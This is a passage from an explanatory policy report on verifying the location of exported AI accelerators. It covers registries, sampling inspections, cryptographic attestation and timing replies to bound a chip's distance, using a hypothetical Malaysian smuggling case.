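Output is the number of dies the fabs make, scrap is the number that fail testing, and known stock is the number of finished chips that have not yet changed hands and so have no transfer to record. Inspectors could measure output without relying on anyone's reports. Shavit suggests continuous video of the key machines in each fab, a method borrowed from the oversight of nuclear fuel production.

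Suppose the fabs make 600,000 dies in a log's first three months. The packaging and test firms scrap 180,000 of them and still hold 20,000 finished chips at the end of the period. The log should then list 400,000 chips, including the 8,000 in the Malaysian order.

| What happened | Chips the log should list | Chips it lists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms logged every chip they sold | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
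| One firm sold 3,000 chips without logging them | 400,000 | 397,000 | 3,000 |
| The firm sold the same 3,000 chips but reported them as scrap | 397,000 | 397,000 | 0 |
| The Malaysian buyer secretly sold 80 logged chips | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

The balance reveals chips that never entered the log, as long as the firm reports its scrap honestly. Reporting 3,000 good chips as failures would raise the scrap rate in this example only from 30% to 30.5%, which could look like ordinary variation. Inspectors would need to count the rejected dies themselves, retest a few and watch the firm destroy all of the rejects.

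Chips that predate the log need an opening count. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare what they hold and inspectors verify the declarations. If an owner hides a chip at this stage, it is missing from both sides of the balance, so no gap appears.

The ten servers that the Malaysian buyer sells in secret don't change the balance either, because their chips already have entries and the total is the same wherever they are. To find them, inspectors need a separate balance for that owner. The buyer received 8,000 chips and has reported none sold or scrapped, so it should still have 8,000. If inspectors count 7,920, 80 have left without an entry. Scher and Thiergart also propose security cameras, so that declared chips can't leave unnoticed between counts.

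If the buyer claims that the 80 missing chips broke down, inspectors can compare that claim with normal failure rates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing centre. At that rate, the buyer would replace about 36 of its 8,000 chips a year, so a claim of 80 would look suspicious. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023) gives an older estimate of about 5% a year, which would allow for 400 failures, enough to hide the sale.

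However, the lower rate is based on very few replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), the source of that rate, covers 11.7 million hours of operation, equivalent to one chip running for about 1,335 years. A rate of 0.45% a year implies only six replacements, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The chips were also in use only about half the time, and a busier data centre might wear them out faster. A regulator could avoid much of this argument by requiring owners to hand over their broken chips.

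### How many checks a sample needs

A count shows how many machines are in a building but not whether they are the registered ones. Inspectors have to compare serial numbers to check that, and with millions of chips they can't compare them all.

Suppose a fraction f of the chips in the registry are not where it lists them. A chip drawn at random is in place with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks all find their chips in place with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

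1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To make this chance at least 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is 299 checks if 1% of the chips are missing and 59 if 5% are. For small f, this is approximately 3/f.

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so if 1% are missing, 299 checks are enough for a registry of ten million chips as well as for one of 8,000. If all 299 checks find the chip in place, the regulator can be 95% confident that less than 1% are missing, but in a registry of ten million that could still mean nearly 100,000 missing chips.

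Regulators may care more about the number of smuggled chips than the percentage. CNAS wanted to detect 10,000 smuggled chips, enough for a large training cluster, among the million it estimated were abroad in 2023. It calculated that 229 checks would do this with 90% confidence, so doing it every six months would take about 460 checks a year. If the stock grows to ten million, the same 10,000 chips are 0.1% of it, and inspectors need about ten times as many checks. CNAS therefore proposed checking one chip in every 2,000 each year.

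At that rate, inspectors would check about four of the Malaysian buyer's 8,000 chips a year, with only about a 4% chance of picking any of the 80 missing ones. CNAS accepts this because its programme is meant to detect large-scale smuggling. If 125 buyers each sold 80 chips, 10,000 would be missing in total, and inspectors would probably pick at least one of them. Shavit likewise suggests that inspectors treat all owners as one pool, since a group of companies could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run.

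Catching this buyer would take a visit to its data centre. The eight chips in a server leave together, so the inspector should sample servers rather than chips. Ten of the 1,000 servers (1%) are missing, so the formula again gives 299 checks. The formula assumes the same server can be drawn more than once. An inspector who never repeats a server needs only 258 checks for the same 95% chance of finding a missing one.

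### When a check can be fooled

These figures assume that an inspector who picks a missing server will notice that it has gone. Dummies like those in the Super Micro case make that less certain. Suppose every missing server has a substitute in its place, and let q be the chance that a check recognises a substitute. Each check then succeeds with probability fq, and the chance of at least one success in n checks is

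1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

The table shows the effect when 1% of the servers are missing.

| q | Chance of detection with 299 checks | With 598 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 95% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 45% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 6% | 29,956 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

When q is close to zero, doubling the number of checks barely helps. Improving each check helps much more. With 299 checks, raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the chance of detection from 3% to 78%.

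The Malaysian data centre has only 1,000 servers, so the inspector can't make 29,956 separate checks. An inspector who examined every server would see each of the ten dummies once. With q at 0.01, the chance of recognising at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Even this may be too optimistic, because the dummies would probably look alike, and an inspector who was fooled by the first would be likely to be fooled by the other nine.

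Clerical errors would also cause false alarms. If 1% of the serial numbers were wrong, 299 checks at a law-abiding data centre would produce about three mismatches.

### Chips that a sample from the log cannot reach

A sample drawn from the log cannot include a chip that the log omits. In the factory example, inspectors could visit all 397,000 chips in the log, find every one in place, and still learn nothing about the 3,000 that the packaging firm sold without an entry.

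Such a sample tests whether the registry is accurate about the chips it lists. It can also reveal a missing transfer if the chip was logged earlier. If an inspector looks for one of the ten servers the buyer sold and finds an empty rack, someone must have moved the server after its last log entry.

To find chips with no log entry, inspectors have to start from the hardware. They could pick machines at random on the data centre floor and look up their serial numbers in the log. But they can only sample buildings they know about and rooms they can enter.

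According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, that might include electricity use or orders for cooling equipment. Inspectors can sometimes notice a problem even without a registry. For example, if a company has supposedly installed thousands of accelerators in a building that could hold only a few hundred, the rest must be somewhere else.

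### Documents, visits, video and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald assess several ways to check where exported chips are, and they think governments could introduce all of them in about a year. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden resales |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Staged equipment and heavy demands on staff |
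| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Fake video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake video or a staged scene |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Relabelled chips and replicas |

In document tracing, an auditor draws a random sample of chips and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the final facility. The licence, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement should agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Language models could do much of the reading, which should keep the cost down.

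Document tracing works poorly after a resale. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the chips, and a foreign company's records may be impossible to get without its government's help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document tracing mainly as a way to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

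Before an on-site inspection, the company sends in its licence, its list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They also confirm the staff's identities, check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels, photograph the equipment and file a report. Testing whether a server works should raise q considerably against hollow dummies, and a signed reply from the chip would raise it further.

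Inspectors also need a reliable list to compare with what they find. US licences and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it has now, and the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. A chip log would fill this gap for chips that have entries.

Advance notice gives a dishonest owner time to borrow servers from elsewhere or set up dummies. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), US officials usually notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check. Avellar and Grunewald would also allow unannounced visits, which would make such preparation harder, though a host government might refuse to permit them.

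Visits are expensive, but each one covers a whole site. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per visit. The inspectors would count the servers and examine a few closely. In the Malaysian data centre, they would find the ten empty spaces as soon as they counted. If dummies filled those spaces, inspectors who examined 20 random servers would have only an 18% chance of picking a dummy.

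Fixed cameras can watch a data centre between visits. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other's recording. Each camera would also hold a cryptographic certificate to make it harder to substitute footage from a different device. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material.

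In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, and then the inside of a server. Asking the employee to hold up a code shows that the video is live, at least if software can't insert the code into a fake scene in real time. Avellar and Grunewald consider such fakes a significant threat. An owner might not need a fake scene, because the employee could walk through a real data centre in another country. The auditor would then have to detect the switch from the exterior shots and the camera's location data.

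The regulator draws serial numbers at random from the registry and tells the owners to send those chips in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip by an established carrier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check the chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. If the chip is late or missing, the regulator investigates or visits the site.

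The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. CNAS assumes that bringing a chip back from China in time would be impractical or easy to detect. That may be true of a whole server, but a single accelerator is easier to carry, and a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler could bring back the requested chip and hand it to the courier in Malaysia. Doing so for every request would be risky, but with one check a year per 2,000 chips, the buyer of the 80 smuggled chips would rarely need to do it.

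The deadline could also cause trouble for honest owners. At the centre that Cui and colleagues studied, taking a server out of service and restarting it can take up to 48 hours, partly because running jobs have to finish first. An owner with 24 hours to ship a chip might have to interrupt those jobs. These interruptions would be rare, though. With a replacement rate of 0.45%, a data centre already swaps out nine of every 2,000 chips a year, and CNAS's programme would add one more. The regulator could also lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime.

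CNAS estimates the cost of its programme at about $10.9 million for 500 requests a year and $11.8 million for 5,000. The cost per request falls from nearly $22,000 to about $2,400, because most of the money pays for staff and equipment that the programme needs at either volume. Both totals are near the top of the range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite for a network that locates chips by timing their replies.

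CNAS would have the chips sent to the US Commercial Service, whose main job is to help American companies sell abroad. Its staff would have to recognise a replica, or a genuine chip with another chip's number on it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, raised concerns about a similar arrangement in a review of firearms exports. Trade-promotion staff carried out some of the end-use checks, and the Commerce Department lacked assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial.

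CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips. This would spare small buyers, but each server in the Malaysian example holds eight chips. A smuggler with enough front companies could buy servers one at a time and never receive a request.

### How many checks the United States can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, and probably few involved accelerators. Inspecting ten million chips at the rate Grunewald recommends would take 8,400 visits a year, more than four times the number of checks BIS completed for all goods.

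congress.wiki (2025) reports that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and describes a bill that would post at least 20. Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or nearly 150 each if there were 11 throughout the year. According to Grunewald, one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

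BIS doesn't choose its checks at random, so the sampling formulas don't apply to them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and used different methods. One staff member looked for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Picking suspicious buyers may well uncover more violations than a random draw. But if those checks find nothing, BIS still learns little about the buyers it didn't pick.

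Some checks are also inconclusive. Officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and rated 38 unfavourable. They rated another 94, or 14%, unverified, meaning they couldn't complete the check, for example because they couldn't find the company or the goods. A regulator who counted unverified checks as clean results would overstate how much the checks had established.

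Other checks never happen. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. It found that 99 were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers hadn't known about these until the audit, partly because their software doesn't alert anyone to overdue checks. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, about one in every 10,000.

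Private auditing firms could provide more inspectors. Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire an auditing firm accredited by BIS. For ten million chips, the audits would cost about $25 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and BIS would need six to 14 people to supervise them. Importers might choose lenient auditors, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that didn't follow it. BIS could also assign the auditors itself, so that a firm would have less to gain from pleasing the company it inspects.

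## What a chip's own signature adds to an entry

An inspector who reads serial numbers off stickers can mistake a dummy for the server it replaced, and reading more stickers barely helps. Recent accelerators allow a stronger check because each contains a device key, a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. In an attestation, a verifier sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer showing its identity and the state of its firmware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation.

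Nvidia developed attestation for customers with confidential data and describes it as proof that a chip is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. A Blackwell chip in confidential mode releases the keys for an encrypted session only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A regulator could record the same signed attestations in a chip log, but it also needs to know who owns the chip and where it is.

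### From factory key to verified report

Nvidia keeps part of the design secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), security researchers pieced the procedure together from the company's driver code, patents and documentation:

1. The factory burns a device identity key into fuses on the silicon. The key is permanent, and only the chip's security processor can read it.
2. Nvidia's certificate authority signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
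3. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with hashes of its early firmware to compute an attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with its identity key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.
4. A verifier collects the five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root key. It checks each signature and asks Nvidia's server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the owner's software might supply a false one.
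5. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a nonce, as the challenge.
6. The chip returns a report containing the nonce and 64 records of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the records with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver.

The researchers examined an H100, and Nvidia also supports attestation on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners can leave the checking to Nvidia's online service, which returns a signed result that others can verify. Intel runs a similar service, but it forwards the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia and issues no result if Nvidia's service is down. A Malaysian regulator could check the signatures on its own computers, but it would still depend on Nvidia for which keys are genuine, which certificates the company has revoked and which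 firmware is authentic.

### Why the challenge must be fresh

A valid report containing the regulator's random 256-bit nonce shows that the chip signed it after the regulator chose the nonce, because the Malaysian buyer can't guess which of 2²⁵⁶ values the regulator will choose. If the regulator instead asked every chip to sign the name of the current month, the buyer could prepare the answers in advance. Before shipping ten servers abroad, it could have their 80 chips sign the names of the next 36 months, then submit the 2,880 genuine reports on schedule for three years.

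The regulator therefore has to supply the nonce itself. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switches that connect accelerators, lets the requester omit the nonce, in which case the equipment's management controller generates one. This is convenient for an owner checking its own hardware, but a regulator could not tell from the report when the device signed it, since the owner could submit an old one.

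A nonce can also tie the answer to a particular log entry. The regulator could compute it as H(d ‖ T ‖ r), where d is the proposed entry, T is the log's latest top hash and r is a random number. The chip can't have signed this value before T existed. If the log then includes the signed report under a later top hash, the chip must have signed before that hash existed. If witnesses timestamped the two top hashes at 9:00 and 10:00, everyone can see that the chip signed within that hour.

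The chip signs any nonce it receives and cannot check whether the log entry attached to it is true. If the distributor and the buyer agree to record a false destination, they can still get a genuine signature from the chip.

### Binding the entry to a key

A chip log could store a hash of each chip's identity certificate next to its serial number. The entry would then refer to the chip that holds the matching secret key, regardless of the serial number on its sticker. If somebody moved the sticker to another genuine accelerator, that chip would sign with its own key and the verifier would see the mismatch. The same check would catch a buyer who presented one chip under many serial numbers.

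The replicas that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would have failed too, since a machine that doesn't work can't answer a challenge. Attestation would raise q in the sampling formula from near zero to near one for such dummies.

A more sophisticated dummy could forward each challenge over the internet to the real chip abroad and return that chip's genuine signature. Researchers have already presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as if it came from their own. An inspector on site can prevent this by disconnecting the server from all outside networks, sending the challenge from a trusted laptop and verifying the report later. A regulator working remotely can't disconnect the server, but can time the reply to estimate the chip's maximum distance.

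### What the signature leaves open

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the facts that a verified report establishes. The latest version has 31 detailed entries, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its firmware version, the status of its certificates and whether the nonce matches. None of them gives the owner or the location. A chip keeps the same identity key when a company sells it, so it produces the same kind of report whether its holder bought it lawfully, smuggled it or stole it.

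A report also goes out of date quickly. If all 8,000 chips respond on 3 March, the log contains good evidence that they were running that day. But the buyer could load ten servers onto a truck on 4 March, and the signatures on the previous day's reports would still be valid.

A chip can't sign anything without power, which is a problem at handovers. A distributor may deliver boxed servers to a loading dock three weeks before the buyer installs them. Avellar and Grunewald point out that remote checks are of little use during shipping and storage. A log could record the handover based on the parties' signatures and mark each chip as unconfirmed until it answers a challenge. But that answer would show only that the chip had reached somewhere with electricity and a network.

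Nothing makes a chip report a transfer, either. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can run attestations daily or on demand, but only through software that the operator installs, and Nvidia calls the service optional. An owner who removes the software from ten servers stops the reports without affecting the chips' work. The service is free, so cost doesn't stop an honest owner from using it. It monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but doesn't attest them, even though the H100 supports attestation. Both models were in servers involved in the Super Micro case.

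When owners use Nvidia's verification service, Nvidia collects the chip's unique identity and the IP address the request came from, which gives it some information about where the chip is. It deletes these data when it no longer needs them for running the service, security or troubleshooting. A regulator that wanted them as evidence would have to ask Nvidia to keep them longer.

Nvidia could also suspend the certificate of a chip reported stolen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a similar practice in phone networks, which check a phone's identification number against a blocklist and refuse to register stolen phones. Nvidia's verification results already include a warning for suspended certificates. Cloud customers who saw the warning could refuse to send their data to the chip, but an owner training its own models could ignore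 it.

### What it takes to copy an identifier

| Identifier | What a forger needs | What the copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label printer | Pass a visual check |
| Serial number in ordinary memory | Software that reports a false number | Pass a check of the server's inventory screen |
| Secret key in fuses | Access to the chip and a way to extract its key | Sign fresh challenges |
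| Secret from a physically unclonable function | Access to the chip and a way to learn or model the secret | Sign fresh challenges |

A physically unclonable function derives a secret from tiny random differences between chips. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Manufacturing variations make each cell tend toward one value, and even the factory can't choose the pattern. Two readings of the same chip might differ in 50 cells out of 1,000, because some cells are nearly balanced, while readings of two different chips would typically differ in about 500. The chip uses error-correcting data to recover the same secret from each reading and can then compute a signing key from it.

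Unlike fuses, this method doesn't store the secret while the chip is off, so someone who opens an unpowered chip can't simply read it. But the secret is present in the circuits whenever the chip signs, and an attacker might measure it then. The name is also a little misleading for a chip log, because a forger doesn't need to clone the memory cells if software with a copy of the secret can produce the same signatures. Ageing and temperature also change some cells, so the error correction has to keep working for as long as the accelerator stays in use.

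### Enrolment and the list of issued keys

A signature is useful only if the verifier knows that its key belongs to a real chip. The maker establishes this through enrolment, when the factory links a key to a device and issues a certificate. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers this step for an open-source security design that chip makers can build into their products. For that design, the factory must program the fuses and install an identity certificate before the device becomes fully operational. A chip with a physically unclonable function also needs enrolment, because nobody knows its public key until the chip first runs.

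In Nvidia's enrolment system for one of its switches, a root authority certifies an authority at headquarters, which certifies authorities at the manufacturing plants, and these issue the device certificates. One of Nvidia's network adapters keeps its factory certificate in write-protected memory and generates two more certificates each time it starts, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

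If the plants keep a list of every certificate they issue, that list provides an outside total to check the chip log against. Every enrolled chip should be in the log, in a firm's stock or on the firm's list of scrapped chips. Any enrolled chip that is in none of these places has left the factory unrecorded. The factory balance in the earlier example could show only that 3,000 chips were missing, while the certificate list also identifies those chips and the plant that enrolled them.

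It makes false scrap reports riskier as well. The factory balance showed no gap when a firm sold 3,000 good chips and reported them as scrap. Whether the list of keys exposes the lie depends on when the firm makes the report:

- If the firm reports the chips as scrapped after enrolment, Nvidia can revoke their certificates. Any of them that later answers a challenge proves that the report was false.
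- If the firm reports them as failures before enrolment, they never get certificates. They stay out of K, so the list of keys doesn't reveal them. Their buyers get chips that can't prove they are genuine and, depending on the design, may not fully work.

A dishonest plant might also issue certificates and leave them off the list. Nvidia could prevent this as Merkle Tree Certificates do, by requiring every device certificate to include proof that it is in a public tree. Nvidia could publish hashes instead of the certificates, so that competitors learned only how many chips it made.

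A regulator can't detect a secret resale from the list or the factory balance. Detecting one would require challenging each owner's chips and counting the different keys used to sign the responses.

Parties other than Nvidia could also enrol a chip. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, lets a data centre operator issue its own certificate for a newly arrived device. Contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom worked on it. A chip registrar could likewise issue its own certificate at a chip's first inspection. If a thief later stole Nvidia's signing key and created certificates for chips that don't exist, the registrar's certificates would still identify the chips it had already inspected.

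The draft also describes a way to limit the harm from secrets stolen during shipping. Some devices can mix extra random data into their keys when they reach the operator. A distributor who extracted a chip's factory secret in transit would lack this data and could not compute the new key. The registrar must still trust the maker's certificate when it enrols the chip, and the draft leaves revocation to other standards.

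### When the suspect owns the hardware

All of this assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting that key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could report a false location. A chip log has the same weakness. The Malaysian buyer could extract the keys from 80 chips, ship the chips abroad and keep a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer their challenges. The inspector would receive valid signatures even after disconnecting the network.

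In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that a related kind of protection can fail. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server and extracted secret keys from the secure modes of Intel and AMD processors, as SecurityWeek reported. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the cost of the equipment for this attack and a similar one at about $1,000. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

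The researchers took these keys from the processors that work alongside Nvidia's accelerators, and did not extract an accelerator's own device key. But Nvidia's confidential mode relies on both the processor and the accelerator. With the processor's keys, an attacker could pass the combined attestation and run AI workloads without the promised protections. According to the forum post, a valid attestation therefore no longer implies that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

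Physical tampering matters more for a chip log than for cloud computing. A cloud provider can keep attackers away from its servers with guards and locked doors. In a diversion case, the suspect owns the building, employs the guards, and can work on the chips for months before anyone visits.

Extraction would still cost money for each chip, because every chip has a different key. If it costs $5,000 per chip and ruins one chip in ten, the buyer would spend $400,000 on its 80 chips and lose eight of them, worth another $400,000 at the earlier price of $50,000 each. If diversion earns an extra $25,000 per chip, the other 72 would bring in $1.8 million, leaving a profit of $1 million. The buyer could report the eight ruined chips as ordinary failures, since about 36 of its 8,000 chips would fail in a normal year. At these prices, extraction would have to cost more than $17,500 per chip to remove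 the profit.

Ansari argues that hardware for verifying agreements should aim to be tamper-evident, because absolute protection against a determined state is unrealistic. The owner of a tamper-evident chip may be able to extract its key, but not without leaving traces. Inspectors would then have a sample of chips sign and examine the same chips for evidence that they have been opened. A chip that is already abroad can't pass the examination, even if a computer in its place can produce the right signature.

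### A signature scheme that has to last

Nvidia's switch documentation lists only one signature scheme, ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and the H100's device key is also an elliptic-curve key. A large quantum computer could calculate such a secret key from the public one. A forger could then work from a published list of device public keys, without access to the chips. Publishing hashes of the keys instead would hide each key only until the chip sent a verifier its certificate, which contains the public key.

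Nobody can replace a key in fuses, but Nvidia could perhaps release firmware that derives a new kind of key from the same fused secret. Owners would have to install the update while ECDSA was still safe, because the chip would use its old key to authenticate the new one. A smuggler might prefer to wait until forging the old signatures became possible.

Firmware updates also have limits. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the security processor on Hopper and Blackwell chips starts from memory that nobody can change and then establishes trust in the other firmware. If that memory supports only an old signature scheme, a forger who breaks the scheme could load false firmware, and no later update could fix the signature check.

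New chips could use ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. Its signatures are large enough to cause problems on the web, but at 2,420 bytes each, daily answers from all 8,000 chips would take up only about 19 megabytes a day. How long ML-DSA will stay secure is harder to predict, because it relies on structured-lattice problems and attacks on such problems are still improving, although none has broken ML-DSA itself. A cautious maker could have each chip sign with two unrelated schemes, such as ML-DSA and one built only from hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both.

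Answers already in the log would keep much of their value even if ECDSA failed. Someone who learned to forge signatures in 2035 could not slip a false report among the 2027 entries, because saved top hashes would expose it as long as the hash function remained secure.

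## What timing a chip's reply can show about where it is

A chip signs a fresh challenge the same way in Kuala Lumpur as in Shenzhen, so the signature alone doesn't reveal where the chip is. But a reply takes longer to arrive from farther away, and it can't travel faster than light. Ping-based location verification relies on this limit. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The reply proves that the chip is not in China if it arrives fast enough, but a slow reply proves very little.

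### The distance bound

Suppose a landmark sends a random challenge and receives a correctly signed reply after time t. If the chip is at distance d, the signal has travelled at least 2d, out and back. It can't have travelled more than ct, where c is the speed of light. So 2d ≤ ct, and

d ≤ ct/2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 150 km of distance. Light in ordinary optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

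The landmark has to time the exchange with its own clock. IAPS describes a version in which the chip starts the exchange by sending the current time, and notes that which side goes first may affect security. An owner who set the chip's clock fast could make a message seem to have left later than it did, which would make the chip look closer than it was. The challenge must also be unpredictable, because otherwise the chip could send its reply before the challenge arrived.

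Signing also takes time. If the chip's security processor took 10 ms to sign, the bound would grow by 1,500 km, which would make many results useless. The chip and the landmark can avoid this by agreeing on a temporary secret key during a slower attestation beforehand. In the timed exchange, the chip computes a hash of the challenge and the temporary key, which can take microseconds. Each microsecond adds only 150 metres to the bound. The temporary key must stay inside the chip, since anyone else who had it could answer in the chip's place.

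### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose the Malaysian buyer's data centre is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from some disputed islets, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 ms.

| Reply time | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance in ordinary fibre | Could the chip be in China? |
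|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | No |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km | No |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km | No, but only just |
| 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 45 ms | 6,750 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A smuggler might have a link faster than ordinary cable. A reply from Hainan would take about 20 ms over cable, but radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light. Through a satellite 550 km above the midpoint, a signal would cover about 4,700 km there and back in just under 16 ms. A cautious regulator would therefore assume that the chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time, and accept that fewer results will be conclusive.

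The reply from Kuala Lumpur might take 8 ms. A straight fibre would need only 3 ms, but cables bend and the equipment along the route adds delay. An 8 ms reply rules out China, because a reply from there would take at least 13 ms. It doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Jakarta, Phnom Penh and Ho Chi Minh City are also close enough for an 8 ms reply at light speed. If the buyer secretly sold ten servers to a company in Singapore, the servers would probably reply faster than before.

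The test works well here because China is far away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The test could also have helped in that case. Russia's nearest border is about 3,400 km from Mumbai, so a reply to a landmark in Mumbai within 22 ms would show that a chip was not in Russia. The test is harder to use in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, because a chip would have to reply to a landmark in the city in less than a millisecond.

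### Why slow replies are inconclusive

An owner can always add delay, for example by having the server hold each reply for 30 ms, but can't make a reply travel faster than light. The owner can therefore make a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China, but not the reverse. This suits export controls, because few owners want their chips to look smuggled.

IAPS thinks the ability to show that a chip is outside restricted countries is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that locating a chip that could be anywhere still has unresolved problems. For instance, to confirm under a treaty that a chip was in Beijing, a verifier would need a landmark in or near Beijing.

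An honest owner's chip can also reply slowly, because internet traffic often takes detours. If traffic between the Kuala Lumpur data centre and the landmark went through Hong Kong, each message would travel about 5,100 km instead of 310 km. The reply would take at least 51 ms, and the bound would grow to about 7,650 km, a radius that includes all of China.

Congestion also adds delay, but the landmark can overcome most of it by repeating the test. Since no reply can travel faster than light, the fastest of 100 replies gives the tightest valid bound on the chip's distance. Repeating the test doesn't help if every message takes the same detour.

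Even so, slow replies can help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 data centres, ten of which have secretly sent their chips to China. All ten reply slowly, but so do about 50 (5%) of the other 990 because of poor network routes. One in six of the slow sites belongs to a smuggler, compared with one in 100 overall. By the sampling formula, 17 random visits to slow sites would give a 95% chance of finding at least one smuggler, whereas the same chance would take 299 random visits across all sites.

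A regulator can also compare chips in the same building. Suppose the fastest replies from ten servers jump from 8 ms to 45 ms while those from the other 990 stay at 8 ms. A change in the building's internet connection would have slowed replies from all 1,000. IAPS suggests treating such jumps as a possible sign that somebody has moved a chip. To disguise the move, the buyer could slow the replies from every server to 45 ms months before the sale. The ten would then not stand out, but the whole data centre would look suspicious.

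### Using several landmarks

Each reply places the chip inside a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 8 ms and one in Bangkok in 14 ms. The chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore and 2,100 km of Bangkok. The Bangkok circle rules out Jakarta, but Phnom Penh and Ho Chi Minh City remain possible.

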